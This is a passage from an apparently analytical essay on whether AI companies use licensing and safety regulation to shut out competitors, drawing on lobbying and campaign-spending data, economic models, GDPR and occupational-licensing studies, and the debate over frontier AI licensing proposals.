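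This is evidence against the idea that safety is the industry's main means of influence, but weaker evidence than it seems. The list of 27 mechanisms has no entry for seeking a rule that burdens competitors, so a company that did so could easily have escaped notice. The earliest articles also date from five months after OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked the US Senate for licensing. The results also depend on the source of the articles, since lobbying appeared in 40 percent of the forum articles but only 3 percent of those from Reuters. Birhane and colleagues do not claim to measure how well any argument works.

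Still, two groups of researchers who are wary of the industry looked for its influence on policy and mostly found companies resisting rules. Safety is probably a less common argument that a few companies use heavily, Anthropic most of all. Those companies may be using it to their own advantage, but that charge does not apply to the industry as a whole.

### Supplying the evidence

A developer can also supply the evidence for the rules it wants. In July 2026, Anthropic (2026) argued that the case for safeguards had grown stronger because one of its models, Claude Mythos Preview, had found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and browser. This is better evidence than most, because a software maker can check whether a reported flaw is real. But Anthropic chose which results to publish and which policies to support with them. It called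 for independent evaluation of models, government authority to block dangerous ones, and tighter export controls on chips, which are the subject of a separate dispute.

The experts who spoke to Wei and colleagues complained more about the information companies withhold. OpenAI, for instance, disclosed less about GPT-4 than it had about earlier models. Academics cannot easily fill the gap, since many depend on companies for the computing power that research on large models requires. One AI ethics researcher recalled asking a circle of people at a conference, all very critical of corporate influence, how many had ever been affiliated with Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, and a large share had.

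American regulators also receive evidence through public comments. An agency proposing a rule must generally invite and consider comments, and some scholars fear that companies use this procedure to swamp officials with technical material. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, looked for signs of this in 40 federal consultations about AI. They collected 13,698 comments and kept 2,664 after removing, among others, very short ones and duplicates from mass campaigns. They used a language model to extract the citations from each comment and tested its accuracy against more than 100 documents they had labelled by hand. They then sorted the cited sources by type and compared different kinds of commenter, controlling for comment length.

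Businesses cited fewer sources than most other commenters. A business comment of typical length cited about four, while one from a university or civil society group cited more than nine. Universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses did. Trade associations cited legal sources about three times as often as individual companies did, so companies may be leaving legal arguments to the associations.

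About half of the business comments cited the company's own work, but businesses were not unusual in this. Just 38 commenters accounted for more than half of all self-citations, and 13 of them were civil society groups, compared with 10 businesses. Tran and colleagues write in their discussion that businesses refer to their own research most often, but in their table universities do so far more often. Notably, 64 percent of the businesses' self-citations were to preprints, which had not been peer reviewed.

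Companies therefore do not seem to be overwhelming regulators with research, at least in public comments. They may still have considerable influence. The business category covers companies of every kind, so data on it are weak evidence about the few that build the most advanced models. A developer describing its own model may also see no need to cite anybody. Tran and colleagues point to earlier work by Yackee and others, which found that businesses have disproportionate influence on final rules.

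### Drafting and lobbying

In Europe, industry helped draft the code of practice that accompanies the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. Birhane and colleagues, citing critics of the code, write that each draft weakened it further until protections for human rights became optional. Experts told Wei and colleagues that companies had also tried to weaken the Act itself by widening its exemption for open-source models and raising its compute threshold, so that fewer models would count as advanced. Companies used their access here to loosen a safety rule, whereas Anthropic has drafted a federal bill that would impose new duties on developers.

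Companies get this kind of access partly by paying lobbyists. Washington lobbying firms earned almost $130 million from AI-related work in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Companies Spend Record Amount on Lobbying* (2026). Issue One, a campaign-finance reform group, compiled the following totals from company disclosures.

| Company | Federal lobbying, April to June 2026 |
|---|---|
| Meta | nearly $6 million |
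| Alphabet (Google) | $5.3 million |
| Microsoft | about $3 million |
| Anthropic | $1.97 million |
| Nvidia | $1.25 million |
| OpenAI | $1.2 million |

These totals cover all of a company's lobbying, and the largest companies lobby on much besides AI. *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) reports that Meta spent another $5.9 million from July to September, again the most of any big technology company. For the same three months, *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*, by the government watchdog POGO, puts OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia at about $7.5 million combined, up 61 percent on a year earlier. POGO seems to count more spending than Issue One does. Its figures imply that the three companies spent about $6.1 million in the second quarter, compared with $4.4 million in the table, so its third-quarter total is not directly comparable with the table.

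Anthropic spent more on lobbying in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, and its topics included export controls and AI safety standards, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). This gives some support to the view that Anthropic is trying to write the rules for its competitors. The support is limited, though, because Meta spends about three times as much and few people accuse it of asking for strict AI laws.

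### Staffing the offices that decide

Companies also hire people who already know legislators. Cédric O, a former French minister for digital affairs, helped found the AI developer Mistral and then lobbied for a provision in the AI Act that would have exempted it from some requirements. Wei and colleagues also describe a top aide to Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, who left for a policy job at Microsoft. Microsoft later became the only company with two representatives at Schumer's first forum on AI. Birhane and colleagues found ten such moves between government and industry in their 100 articles. In four of them, the official owned a stake in a company while holding public office.

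Outsiders can pay the salaries of people who work in government. Some government posts have no public funding, and an interviewee told Wei and colleagues that companies can help fund them. Philanthropies concerned about AI risk also pay such salaries, and critics regard this as a form of capture. Brendan Bordelon reported in Politico in October 2023 that Open Philanthropy was funding more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. The foundation paid the fellows through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit it had helped set up. Most of the foundation's money came from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna.

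The critics in Bordelon's article feared that the fellows would focus Congress on distant catastrophes instead of harms AI was already causing. They also worried that the fellows would favour licensing and so help entrench the leading developers. Open Philanthropy had ties to those developers. It had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic.

Horizon responds that it provides technical knowledge government lacks, takes no position on policy, and leaves fellows to work for the offices that host them. The foundation, since renamed Coefficient Giving, could also argue that it sells no AI models and would not profit from a licensing rule, although Moskovitz's investment in Anthropic weakens that argument. There is also some reason to doubt that technical staff push for heavier regulation. One of Wei and colleagues' interviewees thought that more technical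 expertise sometimes made congressional offices less likely to pursue the most extreme rules.

Foundations also fund the industry's critics. The MacArthur Foundation and the Omidyar Group's AI Collaborative support the Dublin laboratory that led Birhane and colleagues' study. Such funding is a poor reason to dismiss either the study or a fellow's advice. To show capture, a critic would need to identify a bill that a fellow changed in a company's favour and at the public's expense. Bordelon showed that the fellows had access to people writing AI policy, which is a good reason to look for such a bill but does not prove that one exists.

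### Paying for campaigns

AI companies and their executives are also spending heavily on opposite sides of elections. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) counts more than $180 million that AI developers, executives and investors gave ahead of the 2026 congressional elections. The money went to super PACs, which can raise and spend unlimited sums, and to groups that do not disclose their donors.

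Leading the Future, the largest network, supports candidates who want lighter regulation. Its main backers include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Wei and colleagues cite Andreessen Horowitz as an example of a company whose accusations of regulatory capture seem to serve its own interests.

A rival network, Public First, supports candidates who want stricter rules. Public First Action, the non-profit at its centre, announced in June 2026 that it had raised more than $80 million, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Anthropic gave it $20 million in February and another $20 million in July.

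Accounts differ on what Anthropic's money pays for. The press described the February gift as money for candidates, as in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026). Anthropic says that both gifts are only for public education and policy work and cannot be used to influence any candidate's election. Even if Public First Action follows this condition strictly, it matters less than it sounds, because Anthropic's money can cover the education work and free other donors' money for elections.

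Anthropic's leaders and staff can also fund elections directly. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million to the Public First network. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sets Up PAC to Support Allied Lawmakers and Candidates* (2026) describes the company's own political action committee, which employees fund voluntarily and which can give to candidates.

Supporters of AI regulation do not seem to have more money than its opponents. Leading the Future planned to spend $125 million in 2026, according to Bloomberg Government, which is more than one and a half times what Public First Action had raised by June. But Anthropic's $40 million contradicts the claim by Brendan Steinhauser, who runs an AI safety group, that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation", which he made to POGO.

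The two networks spent $50.7 million on the primaries, according to Sledge's analysis of federal filings in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026). Of this, $21.3 million went on one candidate, Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who had written an AI regulation bill. *Anthropic-Backed Group Jumps Into New York Congressional Race* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) reports that a super PAC had spent $1.1 million attacking him by February, and that Public First Action's Democratic arm responded with $450,000 in his support. Bores lost in June. His defeat does not show that the money decided the race, but it may still discourage other legislators from sponsoring similar bills.

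Both networks became more cautious after the primaries. By late October, only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races, and observers told Sledge that the industry had realised how unpopular AI had become. Leading the Future still had $34 million left, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), a summary of Sledge's analysis. The summary adds that the network had routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies, a practice that one watchdog alleges broke federal disclosure rules.

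## How licensing rules keep new firms out

Licensing can hurt a company's competitors more than the company itself in several ways. Complying costs money, approval takes time, and officials may be unpredictable. The law may also exempt products already on sale, or impose duties that some developers cannot meet.

### Raising rivals' costs

Salop and Scheffman's *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983) compares this strategy with a price war. In a price war, a large firm sells more than its victim and so loses money faster, and it can only hope to recover the losses once the victim has gone. If a firm can raise its rivals' costs instead, they cut output quickly, and the firm can raise its price or take more of the market straight away, even if the rivals stay in business. One of the paper's examples is a mandatory product standard, which "may exclude rivals while being virtually costless to the predator".

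In Salop and Scheffman's model, a dominant firm gains from a rule that raises the market price by more than it raises the firm's own cost per unit. Suppose a standard adds $3 to small rivals' unit costs and $1 to the dominant firm's. The rivals produce less and the price rises by $2, so the dominant firm earns an extra $1 on each unit it sells. Consumers usually lose, but Salop and Scheffman allow that consumers may gain if the product becomes worth more to them.

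This version needs a rule that costs the dominant firm less than its rivals, but *Raising Rivals' Fixed Costs* (Hviid and Olczak, 2015) shows that a company can also profit from a rule that costs it just as much as its rivals, or even somewhat more. The paper looks at fixed costs, which stay the same however much a firm sells. Compliance costs are typically fixed, as toy testing was for Mattel and its small competitors. A fixed cost may not change what a firm charges, but it can keep the firm from entering the market. Hviid and Olczak therefore warn regulators that a company arguing for a costly rule, apparently against its own interest, may expect the rule to leave it with fewer competitors. If an AI developer argues for licensing, the fact that it would need a licence too is therefore a weaker defence against the charge of self-interest than it first seems.

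### A worked example

Suppose one company, the incumbent, already sells a product and another is deciding whether to enter. The price is *P* = *a* − *Q*, where *Q* is the number of units sold and *a* is the price at which nobody would buy. Each unit costs 12 less than *a* to make. A company alone in the market earns the most by selling 6 units at 6 above cost, for a profit of 36. If two companies compete, each choosing how much to sell given what the other sells, they each sell 4 units at 4 above cost and earn 16.

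The second company would earn 16 in the market and pay 10 to enter, so it gains 6 by entering. If the government introduces a safety rule that costs each company 7, the second company would end up with 16 − 10 − 7 = −1, so it stays out. The incumbent also pays the 7, but it keeps the whole market and earns 36 − 7 = 29, instead of the 16 it would earn sharing the market without the rule.

The rule reduces consumer surplus, the difference between the most that buyers would have paid and what they actually pay. Consumer surplus here equals *Q*²/2, so it falls from 32, when the two companies sell 8 units between them, to 18, when the incumbent sells 6. Total surplus, which adds the companies' profits, falls from 54 to 47, so the rule still benefits society if it prevents harm worth more than 7. The incumbent gains 13 whether or not the rule prevents any harm, so its reason to lobby is the same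 in both cases.

| | Consumers | Incumbent | Entrant | Total, before counting harm prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 32 | 16 | 6 | 54 |
| Both must comply | 18 | 29 | 0 (stays out) | 47 |
| Entrant exempt | 32 | 9 | 6 | 47 |
| Incumbent exempt | 18 | 36 | 0 (stays out) | 54 |

If the law exempts the entrant, it enters the market. The incumbent pays to comply with the rule and also shares the market, which leaves it with 9 and no commercial reason to support the rule. The total is no higher than when both must comply, because the cost of setting up a second company offsets what consumers save. But consumers are much better off, so the exemption is a bad idea only if the entrant's product is dangerous enough to outweigh their gain.

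Whether the incumbent wants the rule also depends on the compliance cost, which must be between 6 and 20. If it is below 6, the entrant still makes a profit and enters, so the incumbent pays to comply without keeping the entrant out. If it is above 20, the incumbent loses more by complying than it gains from being alone in the market.

### Delay and official discretion

Even a free licence can keep a company out if approval is slow. Suppose the entrant would earn its 16 evenly over one year, after which its product is out of date. Waiting five months for approval would cost it about 6.7, more than the 6 it hoped to gain. The incumbent would have the market to itself during the wait.

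For AI, though, delay could easily hurt the leading companies as well. They release new models every few months, and each one might need approval before it could be sold. A company with the best model has only a short time to profit from its lead, and it would spend part of that time waiting. The company in second place might benefit most. A leading developer has more reason to favor prior approval if the agency approves updates to existing models quickly and examines unfamiliar companies more closely.

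Licensing rules are also harder on new firms when they leave more to officials' judgment. If a law lists the tests a model must pass, a start-up can find out what they cost, but if it requires "reasonable" precautions, the start-up and its investors have to guess what an official will accept. A large company can afford lawyers who know the agency, and it can survive a wrong guess.

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a privacy law that took effect in May 2018, shows how the threat of large fines can frighten small firms. Johnson (2023), in *Economic research on privacy regulation*, gives the maximum fine as €20 million or 4 percent of worldwide annual revenue, whichever is greater. That is two years' revenue for a company that takes in €10 million a year, but only about two weeks' revenue for a very large one. A small developer deciding in 2018 whether to launch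 a product could not have known that regulators would be much gentler with small firms than the maximum suggests. Most of the fines made public by September 2022 were for €10,000 or less, and the seven largest all went to Amazon, Meta and Google.

AI laws vary in how much they would deter a start-up. According to IAPP's *CA's SB 53, EU AI Act are both governance frameworks*, California's SB 53, a law on the most advanced models, caps penalties at $1 million and imposes them only on large developers. The EU's AI Act allows fines of up to €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover for prohibited uses of AI.

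### Existing products and open-weight models

An exemption for products already on sale is even better for the incumbent than a rule that binds everyone. In the example, the incumbent earns 36 instead of 29, and it would welcome a compliance cost of any size because only the entrant would have to pay it. Nobody ends up complying with the rule, since the incumbent is exempt and the entrant has stayed out of the market. Consumers still lose 14, and the rule prevents only the harm the entrant would have caused.

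When states start to license an occupation, they often exempt existing workers and then raise the requirements for newcomers. *Analyzing the Influence of Occupational Licensing Duration and Grandfathering on Wage Determination* (Han and Kleiner, 2021) studied 15 occupations over 75 years and found that licensing raised the wages of these exempt workers by almost 5 percent, a modest gain that they got without the training required of newcomers.

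An exemption for existing AI models would probably be worth less than the one Congress gave to cigarettes, because customers quickly move to newer models. For lasting protection, a developer would need an exemption that also covered the successors to its current models, or one for the company itself.

Some duties are a problem mainly for open-weight developers, who publish a model's trained parameters for anyone to download and run. A closed developer, which keeps its model on its own servers, can watch for misuse, close a customer's account or withdraw the model. An open-weight developer can do none of this once people have made copies. If the law requires developers to monitor users or shut a model down on demand, an open-weight developer cannot comply however much it spends, while a closed competitor may already have most of the necessary systems.

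This could reduce competition a great deal, because other companies can sell access to an open-weight model without paying to train one. But the rule could also be right. If a model could help someone build a biological weapon, much of the danger is that its developer cannot take it back. The fairest test is whether the law regulates something the developer controls. An open-weight developer can test a model before release, publish the results and decide not to release it. It also matters who else has duties. Companies that supply computing power, for example, can at least see who is renting their machines. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act apply only to developers, whereas SB 1047, an earlier California bill that failed, would also have put duties on companies that supply computing power.

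### What Europe's privacy law did to small firms

The GDPR, which restricts how companies collect and use personal data, is probably the best-studied recent case of a rule that imposed similar duties on large and small technology firms. It affected the outside vendors that websites use to sell advertising, count visitors or host videos.

In *Privacy & market concentration*, Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022) repeatedly visited more than 27,000 popular websites during 2018, using a connection that made them look like a user in France, and recorded which vendors each site contacted. One week after the EU's General Data Protection Regulation took effect, the sites were using 15 percent fewer vendors. They had mostly kept the big ones, so concentration among vendors rose by 17 percent, with Google and Facebook gaining the most relative to the others.

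Three quarters of the drop came within two days of the deadline, so it is hard to attribute it to anything but the law. The increase in concentration did not depend on whether a site asked its visitors for consent. It seems that the websites themselves preferred large vendors, perhaps because these offered a better product or looked legally safer. A rule can therefore hurt a small firm even if the firm can afford to comply, because its customers are nervous about relying on it.

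However, both vendor use and concentration were back to their earlier levels by the end of the year. Advertising was the only area where some of the change lasted, with concentration still 6.3 percent higher, down from 25.3 percent in the first week. One reason may be that regulators fined nobody in this industry until the end of 2020, so websites felt less pressure to comply. Vendor use had also been growing for years, which might have hidden a lasting drop. Johnson and colleagues measured market shares, not prices, so their study cannot show how much the change cost anyone.

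Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022) found much larger effects in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, which tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. They report that the GDPR drove out over a third of available apps, and that launches of new apps fell by 47.2 percent. Launches of apps that later became popular fell by nearly as much as launches overall, so the law did not just keep out low-quality apps. Using a model of user demand and developer entry, they estimate that consumers would eventually lose 32 percent of their surplus from apps.

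The figure for apps that disappeared is hard to believe. A reply from the University of Oxford (2022) points out that Google was doing its first big purge of outdated and low-quality apps at about the same time. More than 116,000 apps vanished on a single day in March, weeks before the law took effect. Apple's store, a natural comparison because it had been removing old apps all along, lost only about 8 percent of its apps in the run-up to the law and 10 percent over the quarters that followed. Europe also provided less than 18 percent of the revenue from Google's store, so it would be odd for a European law to wipe out a third of the store's apps.

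The fall in new apps is somewhat more plausible, although the Oxford reply suggests that Google's stricter review also explains part of it. No single figure settles the question, but I would put more weight on what developers reported.

Janßen and colleagues also surveyed 650 German app developers in October 2019. One in seven had withdrawn an app because of the new requirements, and one in eleven had decided not to launch an app they had already developed. More than a third said they did not know enough about the details of the law, and one developer had removed several small apps because the legal situation was so unclear. The survey missed developers who had already given up, so it may understate the harm. Its figures still suggest real damage, but much less than the headline numbers do.

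Johnson's review of the wider research concludes that the GDPR harmed smaller firms more and made the vendor market more concentrated, while the evidence on innovation is mixed. Johnson explains that better estimates are hard to get because the law covers about 30 countries at once and applies to foreign companies that serve Europeans, which leaves few unaffected firms for comparison. It is fairly well established that the GDPR hurt smaller firms more, but not by how much.

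### Occupational licences and trust

Occupational licences allow a cleaner comparison because American states license different jobs. Minnesota licenses dental assistants, for example, and Wisconsin does not. In *A Welfare Analysis of Occupational Licensing in U.S. States*, Kleiner and Soltas (2022) used survey data to compare the same occupation across states where larger or smaller shares of its workers are licensed, adjusting for general differences between states. They estimate that going from no licensing to full licensing raises wages by 15 percent and cuts employment in the occupation by 29 percent.

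Licensing also delays young workers' entry into an occupation by much more than the 0.4 years of extra schooling that licensed workers get on average. This supports the idea that waiting is itself a barrier, though the years a trainee electrician loses are only a loose guide to how a delay of months would affect a software company.

The most interesting result for the AI debate is that customers who cannot tell good work from bad may trust licensed workers more and be willing to pay more for their work. Kleiner and Soltas estimate that this offset 80 percent of the increase in prices. So if licensing raises the price of a job from $100 to $115, customers value the licensed work at about $112. Consumers therefore lose slightly, and workers lose more because higher wages cover only about 60 percent of the cost of the required training. Overall, licensing destroyed about 12 percent of the value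 that the occupation had created.

This average applies to occupations that only some states license. In occupations that every state licenses, such as medicine, Kleiner and Soltas's estimates imply that a licence raises what customers will pay by 50 percent and leaves society better off. That result relies on extrapolation, since there is no state without medical licensing to compare with. But it makes sense that a licence is worth most where mistakes are serious and customers are poor judges of quality.

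In the worked example, the entrant is no longer kept out if the safety rule makes buyers trust the product enough. Suppose the rule makes them willing to pay 1 more for each unit, so the gap between *a* and unit cost rises from 12 to 13. Two competing companies would then earn about 18.8 each before other costs. The entrant makes a profit of 1.8 after paying for both entry and compliance, so it enters, and the incumbent's profit is 11.8 instead of 29. A licence might increase trust more for an unknown start-up than for a famous company that customers already trust. Nobody has yet measured whether this happens in AI, but a hospital or bank could plausibly be more willing to buy from a start-up whose model had passed an official test.

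Johnson mentions another possible sign of trust. Countries whose privacy laws the EU has recognised as adequate have 6 to 14 percent more digital trade. But this recognition also removes legal obstacles to moving data, so trust may explain little of the difference.

Kleiner and Soltas leave out harm to third parties, such as passers-by at a badly run building site, though they acknowledge that such harm may justify a licence. This is a large omission for AI, because the people at risk from a cyberattack or an engineered disease are mostly not the developer's customers. The study is therefore better evidence about the losses licensing causes than about whether AI licensing would be worthwhile.

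### Compliance and training costs in AI

In the worked example, complying with the rule cost 70 percent as much as entering the market. The available estimates for the most advanced AI models are far lower. The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Cost Analysis* (2023) estimated that complying with the strictest version of the AI Act then under discussion would cost between 0.07 and 1.34 percent of the total investment in a model. The estimate is rather old, since it covers models trained with 10^24 to 10^26 operations, and it may be biased, since The Future Society wanted stricter rules. But it would have to be too low by a very large factor for compliance to be the main obstacle at the frontier.

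The most expensive training run now costs hundreds of millions of dollars, about ten times as much as GPT-4 did in 2023, according to Poleg's *The price of the frontier*, which uses data from the research group Epoch AI through July 2026. For a model that costs $300 million, The Future Society's percentages imply compliance costs of about $200,000 to $4 million.

A newcomer would have to pay for more than the training run. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent around $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, of which only about $500 million went on the final training runs of released models. Spending has since risen sharply. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 alone, though this includes more than training. A few million dollars in compliance costs is unlikely to deter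 a start-up that can raise this much.

At the upper estimate of 1.34 percent, the rule in the worked example would cost 0.13 instead of 7. The entrant would still gain almost 6, so the rule would not keep it out, even though the incumbent had paid for the rule.

Official estimates of compliance costs may well be too low. *How Much Might AI Legislation Cost in the U.S.?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, calls such estimates notoriously unreliable. Its author asked three AI models to act as compliance officers under two American rules and got much higher estimates. These guesses are weak evidence, but the complaint is reasonable. Delay could also cost far more than paperwork. If a new model would earn $100 million a month, a three-month review costs its developer $300 million, many times the $4 million above. The concern about frontier licensing therefore depends much more on how long approval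 takes than on what the tests cost.

Existing companies also gain less from keeping one more company out than the example implies. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, measures concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of the companies' percentage market shares and reaches 10,000 for a monopoly. Use of frontier models scores about 1,150, the same as a market of roughly nine equal companies. With the demand in the worked example, each of nine companies would earn 1.44, and each of eight would earn 1.78. Keeping the ninth out is worth only 0.34 to each of the others, compared with 20 for a company that would otherwise have a single rival. The market for the very best models may be more concentrated than this, but it already has more than one company. Akimitsu finds much higher concentration further up the supply chain, including a score of 8,100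 for advanced chip packaging, so a newcomer may have more trouble getting chips than getting a licence.

The worked example fits smaller developers much better. Epoch AI points out that a company that learns what works from the leaders could reproduce their results for a fraction of the original cost. If such a company spends $10 million on a model and faces the same $4 million compliance bill as a much larger firm, compliance adds 40 percent to its costs, which could easily decide whether it goes ahead. Companies like this are also the competitors most likely to force prices down.

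Legislators can avoid this by exempting small developers, and so far they have tended to. As of October 2025, neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act applied to small developers, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025). In the worked example, such an exemption removed the incumbent's reason to want the rule. But an exemption can cover fewer developers over time. Epoch AI projects that a fixed compute threshold will cover more and more models as computing gets cheaper, unless someone keeps raising it. Dickinson argues that agencies often avoid such updates because changing a rule has become so slow and legally risky. A threshold that only the largest developers meet today could then reach the firms behind them within a few years, even if no company lobbies for it.

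## Proposals to license or regulate AI developers by size

The best-known call for AI licensing came from OpenAI, which would itself have needed a licence. On 16 May 2023 its CEO, Sam Altman, told a US Senate subcommittee that a national or global agency should license the most powerful AI systems. The agency could also "take that license away", as The Christian Science Monitor's *ChatGPT CEO to Congress* (2023) reported. Critics predicted that licensing would give the largest developers a legal barrier against competitors. Three states have since passed laws on advanced AI, none of which requires developers to wait for official approval.

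### What would have needed a licence

According to GeekWire (2023), Altman wanted oversight to focus on the few companies able to train the largest models, including OpenAI and its partner Microsoft. He was less clear about other developers. He told lawmakers that he did not want to slow down start-ups or open-source projects, then added, "We still need them to comply with things" (Fortune, 2023).

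Some people with no AI model to sell also wanted licensing. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for approval rules, notes that Jason Matheny, who ran the research organisation RAND, asked the Senate for a licensing regime. It also notes that Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley included licences in their bipartisan framework. The law firm Pillsbury names four more senators, from both parties, who supported a new federal agency at Altman's hearing.

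*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023) worked out the idea in more detail that July. A company would need a licence before widely releasing a "frontier" model, meaning a general-purpose model capable enough that it might seriously endanger the public, for example by helping an amateur make a biological weapon. To get the licence, the company would have to show that it had met safety standards, such as testing the model for dangerous abilities and letting outside experts examine it. The paper also considered requiring a licence to train such a model, because thieves could steal it before release and because developers often use new models internally first.

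Proponents gave three reasons for acting before any harm occurred. Dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, and testers may miss them. Users find ways around a model's safeguards. Once someone has leaked or published a model, nobody can recall the copies.

Anderljung and colleagues suggested 10^26 operations of training computation as one possible dividing line, which would have cost roughly $100 million or more at 2023 prices. They wanted to clearly exempt models below the line to protect small and academic developers. They did not propose licensing the models of 2023, and thought a licence justified only if there was evidence of large-scale danger and milder rules looked inadequate. But they saw that someone could take a freely available model from just below the line and train it past the line. They therefore suggested some minimal requirements for openly releasing models trained with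 a tenth or even a hundredth of that computation, which gave open-source developers reason to worry.

Of the paper's 24 authors, four listed an affiliation with OpenAI, two with Google DeepMind, and one each with Microsoft and the research arm of the AI developer Cohere. According to the paper, not every author endorsed every claim. Anderljung and colleagues warned that licensing could concentrate power in the licensed companies and that regulators who depend on industry expertise could be captured. They suggested remedies such as using independent experts, rotating officials between roles, and requiring a waiting period before regulators could work for companies they had supervised.

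### The objections and the replies

Andrew Ng, who co-founded Google's AI laboratory Google Brain and once taught Altman, called licensing a "colossally dumb idea" that would crush innovation. He also accused some large companies of spreading fear of human extinction because they did not want to compete with open-source AI. SiliconANGLE's *Google Brain founder Andrew Ng says threat of AI causing human extinction* (2023) reports this and a reply from Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, who pointed out that he had left Google to speak freely about the danger. Hinton's reply answers the charge of insincerity well, at least in his own case, but does not address whether a licence would have helped Google.

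Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic of attempting "a regulatory capture of the AI industry", according to Futurism. LeCun objected above all to regulating research and development. He blamed the calls for regulation on leading companies' belief that only they can be trusted to develop AI safely, according to The Decoder's *Meta's AI chief says OpenAI's and Google Deepmind's AI optimism is overblown*. The investor Marc Andreessen said big companies wanted "a government-protected cartel", in which nobody could enter the AI business without large teams of lawyers and lobbyists, Fortune (2023) reported.

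These critics had interests of their own. Meta was giving away its Llama models, and Andreessen's firm invests in AI start-ups. But OpenAI had given them some grounds for suspicion. Ilya Sutskever, then its chief scientist, said in early 2023 that publishing powerful models was unwise and would become dangerous, but admitted that safety was "not yet as salient a reason as the competitive side".

The most developed objection came from Jeremy Howard, co-founder of the research group fast.ai, who had commented on a draft of *Frontier AI Regulation*. In *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, Howard (2023) argues that nobody can guarantee that a general-purpose model will never do harm, just as nobody can build a computer that cannot be misused. He concludes that a regulator who insists on safety must keep the full model away from the public and allow only a restricted service, such as ChatGPT.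 People inside the licensed companies would still have the more useful full model and could use it to build the next one faster. If AI became as powerful as the safety advocates feared, a handful of companies would hold a dangerous amount of power. Rivals and criminals would have strong reasons to steal the models, and the board that issued the licences might become the most powerful body in the world.

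Howard would instead regulate risky uses through liability and require companies to disclose when they connect AI to sensitive infrastructure. Unlike most complaints about capture, his argument gets stronger if the danger is real. It also holds whether or not the advocates of licensing are sincere.

Howard's argument is less convincing where he claims that developing a model "cannot be a harmful activity" because models cause no harm until someone uses them. A developer uses its own model before release, and a thief can use a stolen one, which is why Anderljung and colleagues considered regulating development. Howard himself expected models to be stolen. He also wrote that any of the world's 2,000 largest companies could afford the $100 million or so that a leading model then cost. If so, a licence might well have been a bigger barrier than money, at least for a large company from outside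 the industry.

Anderljung and Korinek (2024), who had both co-written the paper, returned to the subject six months later in *Frontier AI Regulation*, an article for the legal website Lawfare. They agreed that regulating uses would deal with many problems but thought it insufficient for the most capable models. As an example, they cited a study in which researchers removed the safety filters from one of Meta's open models for less than $200. They also conceded that heavier burdens on leading developers might make the market more concentrated, and proposed subsidising smaller developers and using antitrust law against abuses of market power. They still favoured licensing, and for the riskiest systems they wanted the company to prove its model acceptably safe instead of making the regulator prove it dangerous.

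These are sensible remedies, but a legislature can pass a licensing law without adopting them. Subsidies need funding every year, and antitrust cases can take longer than a model stays competitive. Putting the burden of proof on the developer also leaves much to the regulator's judgment, which tends to favour companies that have dealt with the agency before.

### What OpenAI asked for elsewhere

OpenAI was less supportive of regulation when lawmakers had drafted a specific bill. In June 2023 Time magazine published documents showing that the company had lobbied to soften the European Union's AI Act. In a paper sent to EU officials in September 2022, OpenAI had argued that GPT-3, its main language model at the time, was not in itself a high-risk system. A high-risk label would have brought requirements for testing, documentation and human oversight. About a week after his Senate appearance,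 Altman said that OpenAI might leave Europe if it could not comply with the Act, though he soon withdrew the remark.

The European paper came eight months before the Senate hearing, so it is not evidence that OpenAI secretly undid a position it had already taken in public. The two requests are also consistent, because the company wanted strict rules for more powerful future models and light ones for the models it was already selling. That combination was convenient for OpenAI, although its future models would have needed the licence too.

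In August 2024 OpenAI opposed California's SB 1047, the first serious American attempt to impose binding safety duties on developers of the largest models. It argued that Congress should set the rules and that the bill would drive engineers and companies out of the state. In May 2025 Altman returned to the Senate and asked for "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down", according to Fortune (2025). When Senator Ted Cruz asked about requiring companies to get government approval before releasing a model, Altman said that would be disastrous.

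OpenAI argued against prior approval in 2025, when a company that wanted to use licences to keep out competitors would have had a good opportunity to push for them. The Chinese developer DeepSeek had just released a cheap, capable open-weight model, and Congress was alarmed. OpenAI seems to have been adjusting to what legislators were likely to do rather than campaigning for a licence all along. The meatpackers, Philip Morris and DuPont also welcomed regulation mainly when some rule looked likely. OpenAI's 2023 proposal may still have been self-interested, but its later change of position is evidence against a settled plan.

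### From SB 1047 to the laws now on the books

After the hearing, the federal government adopted a reporting requirement instead of licensing. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to notify the government about models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Most of the lawmaking moved to the states.

| Bill | Developers covered | Main duties | Maximum fine | Status |
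|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California | Over 10^26 operations and over $100 million in training computation | Safety plan, reasonable care against catastrophe, means of shutdown, yearly audit | 10% of the model's computing cost, then 30% | Vetoed September 2024 |
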